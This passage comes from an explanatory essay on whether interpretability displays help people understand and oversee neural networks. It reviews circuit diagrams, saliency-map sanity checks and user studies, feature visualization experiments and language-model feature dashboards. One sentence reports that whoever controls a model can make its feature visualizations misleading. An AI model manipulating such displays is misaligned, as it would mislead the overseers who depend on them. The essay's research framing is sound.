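5. The French-cities feature activates the Paris feature.
6. The France feature activates the French-cities feature.

Or they could draw it:

```
"France" ───> France ───> French cities ───┐

├───> Paris ───> output "Paris"
"capital" ──> capital cities ──────────────┘
```

Suppose a reader wants to know how the word "France" affects the output, and searches the list from the top for each link. They read three sentences to find the link to the France feature, six to find the one to French cities, five for Paris and one for the output, 15 in total. To be sure they haven't missed a branch, they have to read all six sentences for each of the four nodes on the path, or 24 in total. In the drawing, one link leaves each of these nodes, so four look-ups are enough to trace the path and check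 for other branches.

A list sorted in the order of the route would narrow the gap with the drawing, because the reader could go straight down it. But whoever sorted the sentences would have to know the route, and therefore the question, in advance. The drawing also works for a reader who wants to start from "capital".

The table gives the number of look-ups needed for a route of four links in a circuit with 60 nodes and 300 links. Each node has ten links, typically five coming in and five going out.

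| Task | 6 links | 300 links |
|---|---|---|
| Find the four links in an unsorted list | 15 | about 600 |
| Check the list for every branch along the route | 24 | 1,200 |
| Check the drawing for every branch along the route | 4 | about 20 |

On paper the drawing has a larger advantage than before. In practice the figure of 20 assumes that the reader can see where each link goes, and with 300 links that is hard to arrange. A drawing of n nodes can avoid crossings only if it has no more than 3n − 6 links, which for 60 nodes is 174. Deleting one link from every crossing would leave a drawing with no crossings, so the number of crossings must be at least

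300 − 174 = 126.

That is a lower limit, which even a perfect layout program might not reach. A careless layout is far worse. If the 60 nodes sit around a circle in random order, any two links without a shared node have a one-in-three chance of crossing. There are 44,850 pairs of links, of which 2,700 share a node, so the expected number of crossings is

(44,850 − 2,700) / 3 = 14,050.

The average link would then cross about 94 others.

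Crossings make graphs harder to read. In *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?* (1997), Purchase tested five layout properties that designers believed to be helpful. Crossings had the greatest effect, ahead of properties such as the number of bends and the degree of symmetry. The angle of the crossings also matters. When 37 people tried to find the shortest path between two nodes in drawings of real networks, they did worse if links along the path crossed at narrow angles. Eye-tracking experiments also show that readers tend to follow links that head toward their target, so they can easily miss a route that starts in the wrong direction.

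Even when every link is legible, the reader of a large circuit may not know which route to follow. If five links leave every node, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 four-link routes from a single starting point. The drawing also can't keep related items close together, which is what made the pulley diagram so useful. A node with ten neighbors can't be close to all of them while they stay close to their own neighbors, so related items end up far apart, as they were in the list.

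There is no fixed number of links at which a diagram becomes hard to read. A chain with hundreds of links can be easier to read than a dense tangle of 40. But the attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues describe can have tens of thousands of links even after pruning, so readers can't trace anything until some parts are grouped and others hidden.

A matrix avoids crossing lines by showing links in a grid, with a row for each node that sends links and a column for each node that receives them. A mark in a cell means that the link exists. To check whether node 12 affects node 47, the reader looks at one cell, however many links there are. Following a route takes more steps, because the reader has to find a mark in row 12, note its column, go to that node's row and repeat. A matrix should therefore be better for checking individual links in a dense network, while a drawing should be better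 for tracing routes as long as its links are legible.

### Predictions for displays of a model's internals

If this account is right, a heat map over the input should help most when the question is which part of the input mattered. An overseer can see at a glance whether a classifier relied on a husky or on the snow behind it. The same map should be much less useful for predicting an output that depends on how several parts of the image combine, because it marks each part separately and doesn't show how they combine. A heat map also gives every pixel a definite color, even when the calculation behind it is unreliable, so people are likely to read more into small bright patches than the method can support.

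A feature dashboard shows example texts side by side, so readers can notice what they have in common. This should help people predict when the feature will be active. But if every example activates the feature strongly, readers can't see where it stops responding and will probably overestimate how often it is active. Adding similar texts that leave the feature inactive should correct this. A plain list of the texts should work about as well as the full dashboard for predicting activation, since the other panels are mostly useful for other tasks. The panel on output effects should become useful when people have to predict the result of an intervention.

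Circuit diagrams should make it easier than lists do to trace a route through a few links, but they should lose this advantage as more links cross. Researchers could test this by showing people the same circuit at several sizes, as a drawing, a sorted list and a matrix. They could also rearrange the nodes without changing any links. If people then explain the mechanism differently, they are reading meaning into the positions.

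Training should help people more with reading attribution graphs than with reading heat maps over familiar photographs, because graphs have more conventions to learn. Novices may find heat maps of internal states harder to read, because these have no familiar picture underneath.

The theory is about effort, so it predicts confidence only if we also assume that people take an easy conclusion for a correct one. In that case, a misleading picture should make overseers about as confident as an accurate one that is equally easy to read. Simplifying a display would then raise confidence even where it did not improve accuracy. An experiment could test this by varying a picture's readability and faithfulness independently.

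## Do heat maps over the input help people judge a model?

Researchers have tested saliency maps on people many times, mostly with image classifiers. The maps help when people need to know which part of an image a model's answer was based on, but much less when they have to predict the model's answer or classify the image themselves. These results are largely what one would expect from research on diagrams.

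### From gradient to heat map

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. If S is the score a classifier gives to a label such as "cat", and xᵢ is the value of one pixel, the map's value at that pixel is

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ,

or how fast the score changes with that pixel. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example of a linear model, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is just its two weights. If the weights are 3 and −1, the first input is three times as influential as the second, and the second counts against the label. Many maps show only absolute values, so a reader would see two bright spots and no sign that they work in opposite directions.

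In a neural network, the gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the current input. For example, a cat detector's score might be x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, where x₁ is 1 if ears are visible and x₂ is 1 if whiskers are. In a photograph with both, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. Changing either value slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the heat map is blank, even though ears and whiskers are the detector's only evidence.

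A method called integrated gradients deals with this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − blank value) × average gradient along the path.

In the cat example, both gradients are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the ears and whiskers each get a credit of 0.5. This is more informative than a blank map, but a reader might wrongly conclude that covering the ears would halve the score. The score would stay the same, because the whiskers are enough by themselves.

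A bright region in a heat map means that a particular calculation attributed part of the score to those pixels. It doesn't show what the network detected there, whether the score depended on it, or whether the dark regions alone would have produced the same score.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Some heat maps may reflect the picture more than the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases.

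Randomizing the model's weights changed plain gradient maps and those from Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarse map. But Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it works backward through the network, produced nearly the same maps as before. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model.

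After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative credit no longer matched the original. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily miss the difference. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both checks.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of images could explain the failures. One dataset consists of handwritten digits on an empty background, so the digit is the only thing to highlight. If the maps of a trained and an untrained network both highlight it, they may look alike because the digit is the right place to highlight.

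Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image mattered. In one, they placed photographs from two groups of objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group, here the espresso. Maps from the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps from an untrained one highlighted both photographs. This was true of Guided Backprop as well as the plain gradient.

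The reply covers only two methods and relies mainly on example images, which readers must compare by eye. But it shows that Guided Backprop maps can depend on the model. Since both methods pass on these tasks, the checks are also less useful for choosing a method. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that nobody should explain a model with a map that is independent of it. Other researchers have also used the checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) offers a new method, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same tests to models that locate objects.

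### What 68 user studies found

These checks involve no users, so they can't show whether a map helps anyone. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies that measured people's performance with saliency maps for images. In the 47 studies that compared having a map with having no explanation, maps improved performance in 26 (55%), made no difference in 33 (70%) and made it worse in 14 (30%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because a single study could find, for example, a benefit for one kind of image and no effect for another.

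The counts don't show how large the effects were, and the studies varied in quality. Only 53% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. Most of the models were image classifiers with older designs, such as ResNet and VGG.

The task made the biggest difference:

| What people had to do | Effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Detect a bias or bug in the model | Most consistent benefits |
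| Identify which parts of the image affected the model | Benefits |
| Predict the model's answer | Mixed, with no consistent benefit in any study |
| Explain why the model confuses similar classes | No benefit |
| Classify everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classify difficult images, such as medical scans | Rarely any benefit |
| Learn to tell similar categories apart | Benefits in a later test |

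Heat maps can help with one task but not with another that looks identical. Colin and colleagues ran three experiments in which people predicted a model's answers. Maps helped when the model relied on a misleading cue and when it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help when it confused two similar species of fox, probably because the model used the same parts of the animal whether its answer was right or wrong. Müller's explanation is that a map shows which parts of an image the model uses, but not what it recognizes there. In studies that added information about what the model had recognized, such as similar example images, the combination always did better than maps alone. But researchers often ran these comparisons to promote a new method.

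Maps were also usually more helpful for judging the model when it was wrong, but they helped people classify images themselves only when it was right. Sayres and colleagues found that maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present, but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

Müller found little evidence about which users heat maps help most, or with which images. The maps seem to work best when a single, distinct object determines the class, and less well when the class depends on how objects are related or on the scene as a whole. Only one study, by Famiglini and colleagues, compared users with different levels of expertise in the subject of the images. More experienced radiologists benefited from finer detail, while less experienced ones did better with ordinary heat maps than with colors that indicated whether a bone was fractured. In a simple classification task,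 AI experts gained no more from heat maps than laypeople did.

The quality of the maps had little effect. People estimated ages from photographs of faces about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. Maps that highlighted sensible places could do harm, because people took them as a sign that the model was right. In several studies, maps made people agree with the model more often without making them more accurate.

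Some of the benefits also depend on a weak comparison. Kim and colleagues found that people classified images better with maps than by guessing, but the labels were "class 1", "class 2" and so on, so the maps were the only clue. Colin and colleagues used a stricter control, highlighting visually prominent parts of the image whether or not the model used them. People predicted the model's answers worse with these highlights than with no explanation, so in that experiment people did benefit from what the real maps showed about the model.

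### Predicting a classifier's answers

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) gave 64 people with technical backgrounds a forward simulation test. Participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. As a guide, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, both correct and incorrect. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph in question.

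People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Confidence was about the same in both groups, typically "slightly confident", so the maps didn't cause false confidence here.

People had the most trouble predicting the network's errors. With the two groups combined, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Guessing would give 50%. People expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs (42.9%). Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design can't establish how people perform on each kind of error, partly because they didn't fully balance the order of the photographs.

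The maps did change what people noticed. When asked what the network responded to, people with maps named things that a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, in 83.9% of their answers, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. People without maps more often mentioned general properties, such as the background or color. Some general properties, such as poor lighting, may affect the network's answer without belonging to any particular pixels, so maps could draw attention away from real causes of error.

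### Expecting the model to see what we see

People may have overestimated the network because they could easily see the cats and horses themselves. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) studied this tendency to assume that a model will classify an image as we would, which they call belief projection.

Bayesian Teaching is a method for choosing explanations by simulating the person who will receive them. It favors examples that would lead a simulated learner to predict the model's actual answer:

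P(choosing these examples) ∝ P(learner predicts the model's answer, given these examples).

Applied to pixels instead of whole images, the same method produces a saliency map.

In the experiment, 631 people saw photographs with two possible labels and guessed which one a network had given. One photograph showed a barn, but the network had labeled it "flagpole", and the heat map highlighted the weathervane more than the building. The network was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs, so someone who always recognized the object and assumed the network was right would score only 33%.

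Yang and colleagues compared people who saw no explanation with people who saw both maps and well-chosen example images:

| Correct predictions | No explanation | Maps and examples |
|---|---|---|
| When the network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The overall gain comes from maps and example images together. Across all the conditions, adding maps raised people's odds of a correct prediction by about 54% when the network was wrong and cut them by about 43% when it was right. Helpful example images instead improved predictions when the network was right, especially for unfamiliar categories.

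The effect of familiarity is further evidence that people project their own beliefs onto the network. When people were more familiar with the categories, they were better at predicting the network's correct answers but worse at predicting its errors. Heat maps weakened both effects, as expected if the maps remind people that the network's answer may differ from their own.

With maps and examples, people got somewhat better at telling the network's correct answers from its mistakes, but much of the change in their judgments was a general increase in suspicion. Without an explanation, they expected the network to be right on 85.3% of the photographs it got right and 67.5% of those it got wrong, a gap of 17.8 points. With maps and examples, they expected it to be right on 78.9% and 56.0%, a gap of 22.9 points.

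More suspicion is useful only if the model is often wrong. If e is the share of cases in which it errs, and people's accuracy on each kind of case stays the same, then

change in accuracy = 11.4e − 6.4(1 − e) percentage points.

The explanations would raise people's overall accuracy only if the model were wrong more than about 36% of the time. If it were wrong 10% of the time, they would lower overall accuracy by about 4.6 points. They could still be worthwhile for an overseer who cares much more about catching errors than about avoiding false alarms.

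### Showing several sufficient regions

A single heat map can't show that the imaginary cat detector could recognize a cat from either its ears or its whiskers. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) looked for real cases. The researchers divided each image into a grid of 49 patches and searched for small regions that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when the rest of the image was hidden. For 80% of images, ten patches or fewer were enough. Some images had several such regions with no patches in common, although most had only one.

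A structured attention graph starts with up to three sufficient regions. Below each region are copies with one patch removed, each labeled with the network's new confidence. The removal continues until confidence falls below 40%. A reader can see that any one of the starting regions would be enough, and which patches each region depends on.

Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 engineering students, who saw two versions of an image with different parts covered and predicted which one the network would classify more confidently. Students with graphs averaged 8.6 right out of 10. Those with heat maps averaged 5.4 or 5.3, depending on the heat map method, and guessing would give 5. The graphs took longer to read, but students who used them were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Students with heat maps were about equally confident either way.

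This is a large improvement, but the task suited the graphs, which show directly how confidence changes when parts of an image are missing. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell when the researchers removed either the clicking or the graph structure, though graphs without clicking still led to higher scores than heat maps. The experiment didn't test whether the graphs help people predict the network's answers to new images.

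### Heat maps for models that use language

Many newer image models also accept text, so a user can request a heat map for any word. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) shows that these maps often highlight something even when the object isn't in the image. For example, a map for "cat" may highlight a dog.

They trace the problem to the way models such as CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, represent words as directions. Related words have directions that partly overlap. If θ is the angle between "cat" and "dog", and the map depends on the word's direction in a roughly linear way, then

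map for "cat" = cos θ × map for "dog" + a map of what is specific to "cat".

Cos θ averaged 0.59 for the names of 1,000 image categories, so the overlap can be large. Bilgiç and colleagues correct the map by removing the part of the word's direction shared with related words.

In one test, 200 people looked at heat maps and guessed which of two objects in the image, if either, the model was focusing on. Correcting the maps raised their accuracy, confidence and trust. But the test measured how well people could read the maps, not how well they could judge the model, and it had no group without maps.

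Correcting a map to make it clearer could also hide a real confusion, because the model still uses the uncorrected direction. If the model gives "cat" a high score for a photograph of a dog, highlighting the dog may correctly indicate why. Bilgiç and colleagues partly address this with a test that hides and reveals pixels in order of their importance on the map. With the model's original scoring, the corrected maps did slightly better than the uncorrected ones for three of four methods and about the same for the fourth.

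In language models, the usual heat map is an attention map, which shows how much each token draws on the others. An attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention layer, computes

output at position i = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + aᵢ₃v₃ + …,

where vⱼ is information from position j and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The map displays the weights, often as lines of varying thickness between words. A thick line from "Labradoodle" to "dog" makes it tempting to conclude that the model has recognized a Labradoodle as a kind of dog.

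That conclusion assumes that each position still represents its original word. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) found that by the middle layers, the numbers at a position had become much less similar to those of the word that started there, because each layer mixes in information from elsewhere. The maps still looked linguistically meaningful after the researchers shuffled the words' representations, swapped positions or added noise to the attention calculation. As with the Guided Backprop maps of birds, a sensible-looking pattern was poor evidence of what the model had computed. The study didn't measure how readers interpret the maps, so it casts doubt on their faithfulness but doesn't show how often people draw the wrong conclusion.

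## Do images of what a unit responds to help people predict it?

A saliency map covers one input at a time, while feature visualizations are synthetic pictures of what a unit responds to, meant to help people predict its activation on images they haven't seen. Experiments show that people learn something from these pictures, but they learn as much or more from ordinary photographs that activate the same unit. Neither kind of picture helps much with inputs that activate the unit only moderately.

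### From noise to a picture

The technique behind feature visualization is activation maximization. If f(x) is a unit's activation for an image x, the goal is to find the image that makes it as large as possible:

x* = arg max f(x).

Nobody can check every possible image, so a program starts from random noise and improves it in small steps. At each step it calculates the activation's gradient, as a simple saliency map does for an output score, then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as

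x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. The program can get stuck at an image that no small change would improve, even though a very different image would activate the unit more, so different starting noise can lead to different pictures.

Without further guidance, this process tends to produce speckled patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x) for images that look unnatural, and the program maximizes

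f(x) − λR(x).

One common penalty, which *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes, is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels. A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 for the first row and 4.5 for the second, and λ is 0.5:

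speckled row: 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5

single edge: 4.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.0

The program selects the edge, although the unit responds more strongly to the speckles. So a legible picture depends on the penalty the researchers chose as well as on the unit. They also shift and rotate the image slightly while the program runs, and may add a term that makes several pictures of the same unit differ. Chris Olah and colleagues published the best-known version of this method in 2017, and the earliest experiments below used it.

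The finished synthetic images are still very different from the images the network normally receives. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that synthetic images activated units about ten times as strongly as photographs chosen for their strong activations. When they stopped generating a synthetic image once it activated the unit as strongly as a photograph, it hardly showed anything meaningful.

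A simpler alternative to generating images is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and display the ones that activate the unit most, called natural exemplars. These can be ambiguous because features often occur together in photographs. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, for example, so nine photographs of dogs won't show which of the two a unit responds to. Supporters of feature visualization expected synthetic images to separate such features better, because the program that generates them adds only what raises the unit's activation.

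Marking the most active patch of each photograph doesn't always show what activated a feature. In a vision transformer, attention mixes information from across the image, so a feature may be active in one patch because of something in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature that seemed to respond to open mouths but also needed the eyes and nose of a roaring face.

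### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues compared synthetic images with photographs in a forward simulation test on GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier also known as Inception V1. On each trial, people saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, either all synthetic or all photographs. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. One was among the photographs that activated the unit most and the other among those that activated it least, which made the task as easy as possible.

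Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and much more often reported being very confident.

These participants all knew about neural networks. A second experiment compared 10 such experts with 13 laypeople and found no significant difference (p = 0.44). With groups this small, it could have missed a modest advantage for experts. But the result makes sense, because the task is to match pictures, which doesn't require learning any conventions.

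The second experiment also varied how many images people saw. With one strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and about 65% if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images, so the extra images helped much more when they were photographs. Some participants said the weakly activating images were important for ruling out one of the two answers.

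In an online replication with 260 people, those who saw photographs were right 84% of the time and those who saw synthetic images 65%. People did better with photographs than with synthetic images even for units that Olah and colleagues had selected as especially easy to interpret, and they predicted these units only slightly better than others.

One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural inputs. Testing on photographs is right for someone overseeing a model that classifies photographs.

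### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause. The first experiment didn't test this, so Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict how changing an input would affect a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with a square covering part of it. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

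Five groups of 50 people did the task online. Those who saw feature visualizations were right about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no reference images. The other three groups saw photographs that strongly activated the unit, a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. They scored 66% to 67%, so feature visualizations had no clear advantage over these alternatives.

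Even without reference images, people could do better than chance because the photographs contain clues. Always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer region. The best display scored only about 5 points higher than these rules, which ignore the unit.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Some units, such as one that seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black, were much easier to predict than others. The squares used to cover part of each image were large, with sides 40% as long as the image's, so they often couldn't cover an eye without covering much of the face. Synthetic images might still have an advantage with more precise interventions.

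Researchers have since developed methods that produce clearer pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar occlusion test of one such method, MACO, with 174 people and three networks. Both the type of visualization and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly, so results for the 2017 method may not apply to its successors. In a study of another method, *VITAL* (2025), 58 people rated its pictures highly far more often than those of other methods. Without hints, they also described the content of its pictures more accurately. The accuracy result is more informative than the ratings, but the study compared VITAL with other synthetic methods, and a new method also needs to outperform photographs, which are easier to produce.

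### Are newer models easier to read?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether individual units become easier to understand as models and their training sets grow. This seemed plausible because a larger network has more units, and so may rely less on superposition, and because models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. The study used the two-photograph task on nine models, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people answered questions about 767 units.

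People scored around 80% with photographs for every model, and synthetic images were always less helpful. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the latest designs were slightly harder. Synthetic images helped more when one of the networks had been trained to resist adversarial inputs, which are images altered to fool a model, but photographs were still far more helpful.

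The two-photograph task has a flaw that makes such comparisons unreliable. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking. These reveal almost nothing about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The weakly activating photographs remained, so people could work out what the unit did not respond to and eliminate an answer.

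ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses their order, leaving about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that don't offer a choice of answers. They also used SAE features instead of single units, because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. For each feature, people saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and nine heat maps showing where it was active. In one task, people clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence.

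The score for a click depends on the heat map of the new photograph. If p is the percentage of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m is the percentage with a lower value than the map's average, then a click above the average earns

score = 50 + 50 × (p − m) / (100 − m).

For example, if m is 70 and p is 85, the score is 75. A click on a spot with the average value scores 50, which the researchers treat as chance level.

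The study included 13,400 responses from 377 people about six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, which learn from labeled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which learn from unlabeled or captioned images and serve as a basis for many tasks.

| Model | Learned from | Median click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labeled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
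| ViT-S (smaller) | Labeled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captioned images | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabeled images | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captioned images | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabeled images | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models were harder to interpret than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. Confidence was most misleading for DINOv2. People were surest of their descriptions of its features, but those descriptions agreed least with one another, and its click scores were the lowest.

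Features were easier to interpret in models whose features tended to be active in small, well-defined regions. The correlation with click scores was 0.91, but it comes from only six models. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual units in their 2023 data. The models' performance on other tasks, such as classifying images, did not correlate significantly with how easy their features were to interpret.

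Comparing two versions of one model gives stronger evidence. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested DINOv2 before and after other researchers trained it further on people's judgments of which images look alike. The click score rose from 71.2 to 86.8 and the features became more confined to particular regions, but classification accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

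These experiments compared models, and everyone saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heat maps together, so the scores don't show whether the synthetic image helped. The heat maps used to determine the correct answers are themselves estimates, but scoring the clicks with a different heat map method ranked the models in broadly the same order.

### What a maximum leaves out

Synthetic images and top photographs have the same basic limitation. Imagine three units whose activation depends only on how much of an image is yellow:

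| Share of image that is yellow | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A responds in proportion to the amount of yellow in an image, unit B responds only when the image is almost entirely yellow, and unit C responds to any reasonable amount of yellow. But a completely yellow image activates all three most, and an image with no yellow activates them least. Someone who saw only those two images couldn't tell the units apart or predict how each would respond to a half-yellow photograph.

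Most inputs activate a unit neither very strongly nor very weakly. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested less extreme photographs on two of the models, which made the two-photograph task slightly harder. The reference images stayed the same, but the new photographs no longer came from the very ends of the ranking. The strongly activating one was at the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than nearly all other photographs did. Even so, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic images.

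Accuracy with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Some decline is unavoidable, because two images with similar activations are harder to tell apart. But units that were easy to interpret at the extremes did not always stay easy at less extreme activations. The 82% and 92% in the first experiment are therefore close to the best people can do, and are weak evidence of how well people would predict a unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

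Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a mathematical version of this limit. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and the images that produce them. They can ignore the images and always predict the value halfway between, and their error will never exceed

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

For the three yellow units, this means always predicting 0.5 and never being wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller maximum error. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same extreme images and activations for which the prediction is at least this far off on some input. The two images also don't guarantee that a person can tell whether a new activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

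Stronger guarantees require already knowing a lot about the unit. For example, if its activation is a straight-line function of a single number, the values at the two ends determine every value in between. It isn't enough to know that the activation never falls as the inputs rise, which is true of all three yellow units.

The theorem is about the worst case. Training doesn't produce arbitrary units, and people often score better when they see extreme images. But the theorem does mean that people can't trust such an image without checking it against other inputs.

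Geirhos and colleagues also found that GoogLeNet processes synthetic images differently from photographs. They compared the activations produced by a feature visualization of a class, such as "cat", with those produced by photographs of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those produced by photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar in later layers. A synthetic cat can therefore activate the "cat" unit without activating the same earlier units as a photograph of a cat. The paper also shows that someone who controls a model can make its feature visualizations misleading.

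### A source of hypotheses

The best defense of these images is that they can suggest what a unit does, even if they don't prove it. Olah and colleagues themselves wrote in 2017 that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it to explore a network rather than to confirm a conclusion, and advise combining it with other methods.

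An engineer who sees a synthetic image of yellow and black stripes might suspect that the unit detects bees. The engineer can test this by measuring the unit's activation on photographs of bees, taxis, warning tape and zebras, including some that activate it only moderately. If warning tape activates the unit as strongly as bees do, the engineer's guess was too narrow, but the image was still useful.

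None of these experiments tested this way of working, because participants had to answer without trying out their ideas on the network. A suitable test would let people choose which images to run through the network, and would measure how quickly they reached an accurate description of the unit with and without a synthetic image to start from. Photographs would again be the natural comparison, since they can suggest hypotheses too. Using synthetic images to look for faults that researchers have planted in a model comes closer to this test.

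The defense also depends on people checking their ideas, and the DINOv2 results are concerning. Someone who already feels sure what a feature represents has little reason to look for photographs that would prove them wrong.

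## Do feature dashboards tell people what a language model's feature does?

Feature dashboards mostly show real text, so they avoid the strangeness of synthetic images. But they give the most space to the strongest activations and therefore leave out much the same information as those images do. A reader can learn what activates a feature most, but will find it harder to learn what activates it weakly or which texts fit its label without activating it. Researchers have built several systems for browsing features, but their user tests mostly measured satisfaction.

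### Reading a dashboard panel by panel

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published an early and influential set of dashboards in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained an SAE on a small, one-layer language model. One of the SAE's 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Because a program can easily recognize Arabic characters, they could check what the dashboard seemed to show about this feature.

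The most prominent panel on a dashboard usually lists the texts that activate the feature most. Each is a short snippet, with color marking the tokens where the feature was active. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the public website Neuronpedia finds these texts for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Neuronpedia runs 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each (about 4.7 million tokens in total) through the model and records the feature's activation on every token. The panel shows what activated the feature most in that collection, which is a good basis for a first guess at what the feature does.

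Even that guess can be wrong if the feature depends on words outside the snippet. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) describe SAEfarer, a tool that lets people test a feature on their own text. They warn that pasting in one of the tool's own snippets may produce a different activation, because the rest of the original passage is missing.

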